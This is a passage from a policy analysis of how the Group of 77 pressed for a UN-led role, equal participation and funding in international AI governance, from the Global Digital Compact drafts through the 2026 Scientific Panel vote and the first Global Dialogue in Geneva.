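The Group's language became more general again. On 8 May Uruguay called on its behalf for "strengthened financing mechanisms" and for "adequate, predictable and accessible" money, close to the wording that the co-facilitators had cut from Rev 2. At the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the Group wanted states to start using the "innovative voluntary financing options" in Guterres's report. Neither statement mentioned the fund. The Group may have decided that the Compact's agreed phrase was easier to defend, or its members may care more about getting money than about which body distributes it. The Group did not mention a donor to the fund in any of its three statements, and it would probably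 have welcomed one if there had been any.

Around the same time, Guterres said that he would "soon" present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. A related idea, a UN-supported network of centres for AI capacity building, had progressed further, and more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. A government can do this at little extra cost by nominating a centre it already runs.

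In late 2026 the fund still appeared to be a proposal, and developing countries were short of much smaller sums. Zambia, whose ambassador had helped to write the Compact, abstained when a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so most of the work of raising $3 billion will fall to his successor.

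## The UN's role in governing AI

The Group wanted a say in the rules for AI as well as access to the technology. At the consultations of May 2023, Guevara Rodríguez suggested that the Compact could explore "norms, principles and regulatory standards" for AI, with developing countries taking an effective part, but he did not say where governments should write them. On 12 February 2024, Kwoba asked on the Group's behalf for "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on the international governance of AI, with the UN in the leading role. Ikondere called that role "vital" later the same month.

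The two demands are linked because a leading role for the UN would move decisions on AI to the General Assembly, where the Group is strongest. Every state has one vote there, however poor it is, and the Group's members hold more than 130 of the 193 votes.

### Who had a seat

The best evidence for the Group's case is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's Advisory Body. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. In its announcement of the report, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, the UN warned that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people" without their having a say in the decisions.

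The figure of seven is less striking than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The figure of 118 is harder to discount. The experts left out three UN texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and developing countries took part in all three. But their involvement supports the Group's case, since it suggests that poorer countries are included when the UN runs the process. They may not gain much influence this way, because none of the three texts is binding.

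In an early written contribution to the Compact, the United States said the section on AI should support a risk-based approach "as embodied in" a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The framework may well be a good one, but no other government had a vote on it, which is the kind of thing that worried the Group.

### The American paper

On 25 March 2024, a week before the zero draft came out, the Advisory Body briefed states on early versions of its proposals. The scientific panel would report every six months and give early warning of risks, and a high-level group would meet every year to discuss AI governance. The co-facilitators put versions of both into the zero draft, along with the fund.

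The Biden administration responded with a confidential paper to other governments, which Lynch (2024) quotes at length in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for the development news site Devex. "Any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature," the administration wrote. It accepted that the UN had a "unique role" in building consensus on AI, but did not think the UN should be at the centre of governments' work on the subject.

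The Americans mainly argued that nobody had shown what the existing UN agencies could not do. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasting. The Americans also thought a new forum for debate might duplicate the Internet Governance Forum. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and thought trying might be counterproductive.

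The UN's specialized agencies would have given developing countries a seat, since nearly every country belongs to them. But experts on food or weather are not well placed to decide how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. In 2024 governments were discussing that mainly at the AI safety summits, which Britain had started the year before. Attendance was by invitation only, and most of the Group's members were not invited.

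Like the United States, some other countries of the global North preferred to strengthen existing bodies, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024). Diplomats told Lynch of a "turf war" inside the UN, where the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO argued that they already did what the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was proposing.

The Group, too, wanted new bodies only where they would fill gaps. In its response to the zero draft, it pointed to "their budgetary implications" and the UN's shortage of cash. According to Australian figures reported by Global Policy Forum, 51 member states had not paid their full share of the UN's regular budget in 2023, and 140 had paid late. The Secretariat was also restricting hiring.

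The Group and the United States applied much the same test to new bodies but disagreed about what counted as a gap. For the United States, a gap was a task that no agency could do, while the Group also cared about who took part in the work.

### Governments, companies and engineers

An older argument about who should govern the internet lay behind the one about new bodies. Under the multi-stakeholder model, which Western governments favour, governments share rule-making with companies, engineers, academics and civil society. Under the multilateral model, governments decide and may consult the others. In August 2023, the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) already warned of a shift towards multilateralism in Guterres's proposals for the Compact. The paper came from outside advisers to the coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

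In public, the Group combined the two models. In one speech, Kwoba called for the UN system to support internet governance "with a multistake holder approach" and asked states to reaffirm their sovereign right to set national rules for internet use. In April, the Group spoke of "governments' leadership" on internet public policy.

The Group and China went further in amendments they proposed privately in June 2024, a copy of which Devex saw. According to *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024), the amendments would have given governments at the UN a "leading role" in deciding how the internet is run. They would also have downgraded the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, where engineers and other non-governmental experts have a voice.

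The part about the World Summit is puzzling, because in February the Group had asked the co-facilitators to treat the summit's agreements as one of the pillars of the Compact, and in April it wanted the links between the two made clearer. Perhaps the Group valued the agreements governments made at the summit more than the open meetings that grew out of it, but this is a guess, since the amendments are not public.

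In early July more than 30 internet pioneers and engineers protested in an open letter to Guterres and Gill. They included Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. Lynch reports that the amendments partly prompted the letter. The signatories feared that some proposals "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", and complained that governments were writing the Compact with little help from the people who run the networks.

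David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, told Devex that the internet works across borders because engineers keep its networks technically compatible, though some governments, such as those of China and Russia, can block it. He said that the more this technical work moves to UN headquarters, the more it will be dominated by states, and that compatibility could slowly suffer.

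Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, who signed the letter, thought this applied fully to AI and called centralisation "a recipe for disaster" there too. Kaye was less sure, and saw nothing inherently wrong with the UN acting as a clearing house for research on AI.

Kaye's distinction seems right. Engineers from anywhere can join the bodies that set internet standards. Nothing similar governs the most capable AI models, which a few companies develop in private, so there was no open, bottom-up system for the UN to damage.

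The UN replied that it wanted companies, engineers and human rights advocates to take part as well as governments. In its leaked draft, the Advisory Body added that equity required more voices "beyond the current concentrations of decision-making in the AI technology sector". This is a fair criticism of the multi-stakeholder model, which is open to anyone but costs money to attend. A large technology company can send a team of specialists to every meeting, while a small country's ministry may not be able to send anyone. However, governments do not always represent their people, and several of the Group's members censor the internet.

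The Group lost most of the argument over the internet. In Rev 2, the co-facilitators reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". In the adopted Compact, states agreed instead that internet governance must stay "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and described the Internet Governance Forum as the primary platform for discussing it. But they also referred to "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from the World Summit's 2005 meeting in Tunis that developing countries have long used to argue for a larger role for governments.

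### From "central" to "important"

On AI the result was more mixed, as the successive drafts show.

| | Zero draft | Rev 2 | Rev 3 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Critical" | "Important" |
| Scientific Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning where necessary | Every year | No schedule |
| Scientific Panel's membership | Nothing on geography | "Balanced geographic representation" | "Balanced geographic representation" |
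| Who takes part in the Global Dialogue | Experts, including those of government AI safety institutes | Member states, with input from others | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| How often the Global Dialogue meets | Every year | Every year | Not stated |

None of these versions described the UN's role as "leading", the Group's own word. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* came close with "central", but the co-facilitators weakened the adjective in later drafts until it became "important" in Rev 3. Paragraph 54 of the final Compact kept that word. The United States had made clear that it disliked a central role for the UN. Lynch reports that China had already changed a similar phrase in its own General Assembly resolution to win American support.

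The verbs describing the UN's role grew stronger, even though the adjectives were weakened. In the zero draft, the UN was only "supporting" AI governance. The co-facilitators added "enabling" in Rev 2 and "shaping" in Rev 3. An organisation can support governance by providing meeting rooms and interpreters, but shaping it implies some influence over the content, so the Group may have lost less than the adjectives suggest.

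The Group of 77 got more of what it wanted on equal participation. By Rev 2, the chapter on AI opened with the need for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", which is close to what Kwoba had asked for in February. The phrase remained in the adopted text.

The Panel became more representative but less useful for warning of new risks. Digital Watch notes that Rev 2 also removed the Panel's task of contributing to common definitions of AI and common methods for assessing it. There is no sign that the Group asked for any of these cuts, and its members probably had the most to lose from them. A government with its own AI safety institute can follow new risks without the UN, but one without an institute would have learned a good deal from a report every six months.

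The Dialogue changed the most between drafts. Few developing countries had an AI safety institute in 2024, so many governments could have had no obvious representative under the zero draft. In Rev 1 the co-facilitators turned the Dialogue into an "International Contact Group", and in Rev 2 they restored the name and made it a meeting of member states. This version was the closest to the Group's wishes. Fifteen days later, in Rev 3, the co-facilitators put companies, experts and civil society back alongside governments. They also decided that the Dialogue would take place "in the margins" of existing UN meetings, which saved money and partly answered the American complaint about duplication.

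### Setting up the two bodies

States still had to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the negotiations, which began in January 2025 and took eight months. Kenya negotiated for the Group, which wanted strong provisions on capacity building, a real part in nominating experts, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a firm intergovernmental framework.

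At one point the Group seemed likely to get a substantial outcome. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a draft of 17 July under which governments would have negotiated a declaration on AI governance to inform the Compact's 2027–28 review. It also encouraged a broad mix of countries at different levels of technological development, particularly developing ones.

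The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Panel would have 40 experts. Iraq, which chaired the Group that year, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned other states not to mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. The Group seems to have made concessions. The European Union was happier; it had pressed throughout for the Panel's scientific independence and a multi-stakeholder Dialogue.

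The United States let the AI resolution pass without asking for a vote, though it forced one the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

### The United States says no

That restraint had ended by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI.

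On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members, and this time the American delegation demanded a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

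The Biden administration had also opposed a panel, but evidence of a gap that no agency filled could in principle have resolved its objection. The Trump administration objected to the UN doing this work at all, and better evidence would not change that position.

The Assembly appointed all 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian expert because of his links to the Russian state. The other 72 member states did not vote. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all American allies, joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel.

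Uruguay, now speaking for the Group, regretted the call for a vote. The Group had wanted a selection that was "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" and ensured regional diversity. Two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, had withheld their support, a small split for a bloc of this size. Guterres made the same argument as the Group, saying in remarks carried by Newsday that the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

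The American refusal matters more than one would expect from the count, because many of the leading AI companies are American and the Panel has no power to make them share what they know about their models.

### The first Dialogue

In January 2026, while states were planning the Dialogue, the Group again took up the question of who should run it, asking for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the results. It said that this should guide the Dialogue's format, location and list of participants. In April it asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries.

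The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international forum on AI in which all 193 member states took part. All were entitled to attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. Participation was still much broader than in the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body had examined. More than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended.

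In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the Group, thanked the chairs and secretariat, and pressed for money for capacity building. UNESCO and the ITU led the secretariat, with support from Gill's office. Two years earlier, both agencies had opposed Gill's plans. Giving them the lead was close to what the Biden administration had recommended, but by then the US government no longer wanted the meeting to take place.

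China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Many of the Group's members would like to buy from both China and the United States, so this was a shrewd appeal. While supporting a leading UN role, Jia also invited delegates to a high-level meeting on global AI governance that China was about to host.

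Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) notes that the Panel presented its first report, which its 40 experts had written in three months. One of them, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards (Wang and Chen, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026). He thought that open-source AI would let these countries adapt the technology to local needs.

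Song's diagnosis supports the Group's case for linking governance to capacity building, since a country that cannot test a model can say little about how others should test it. He also praised China for building AI capacity in developing countries through the UN. Wang and Chen, who work for China's state news agency, may have singled out that remark, but it will not reassure governments that worry about the independence of the Panel, whose members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity.

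The Dialogue's main result was the two chairs' own summary of the meeting, which no state has to accept. The chairs listed AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and multi-stakeholder cooperation among the recurring themes. Governments reached no agreement, and a list of themes falls well short of the "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" the Group had called for at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025.

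The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The location suits small countries, because almost all of them keep a diplomatic mission there, but the host country, the United States, is also the one that most opposes the meeting. Governments had not regained the consensus of August 2025 by late 2026, when a General Assembly committee again had to vote on a draft resolution on AI governance.
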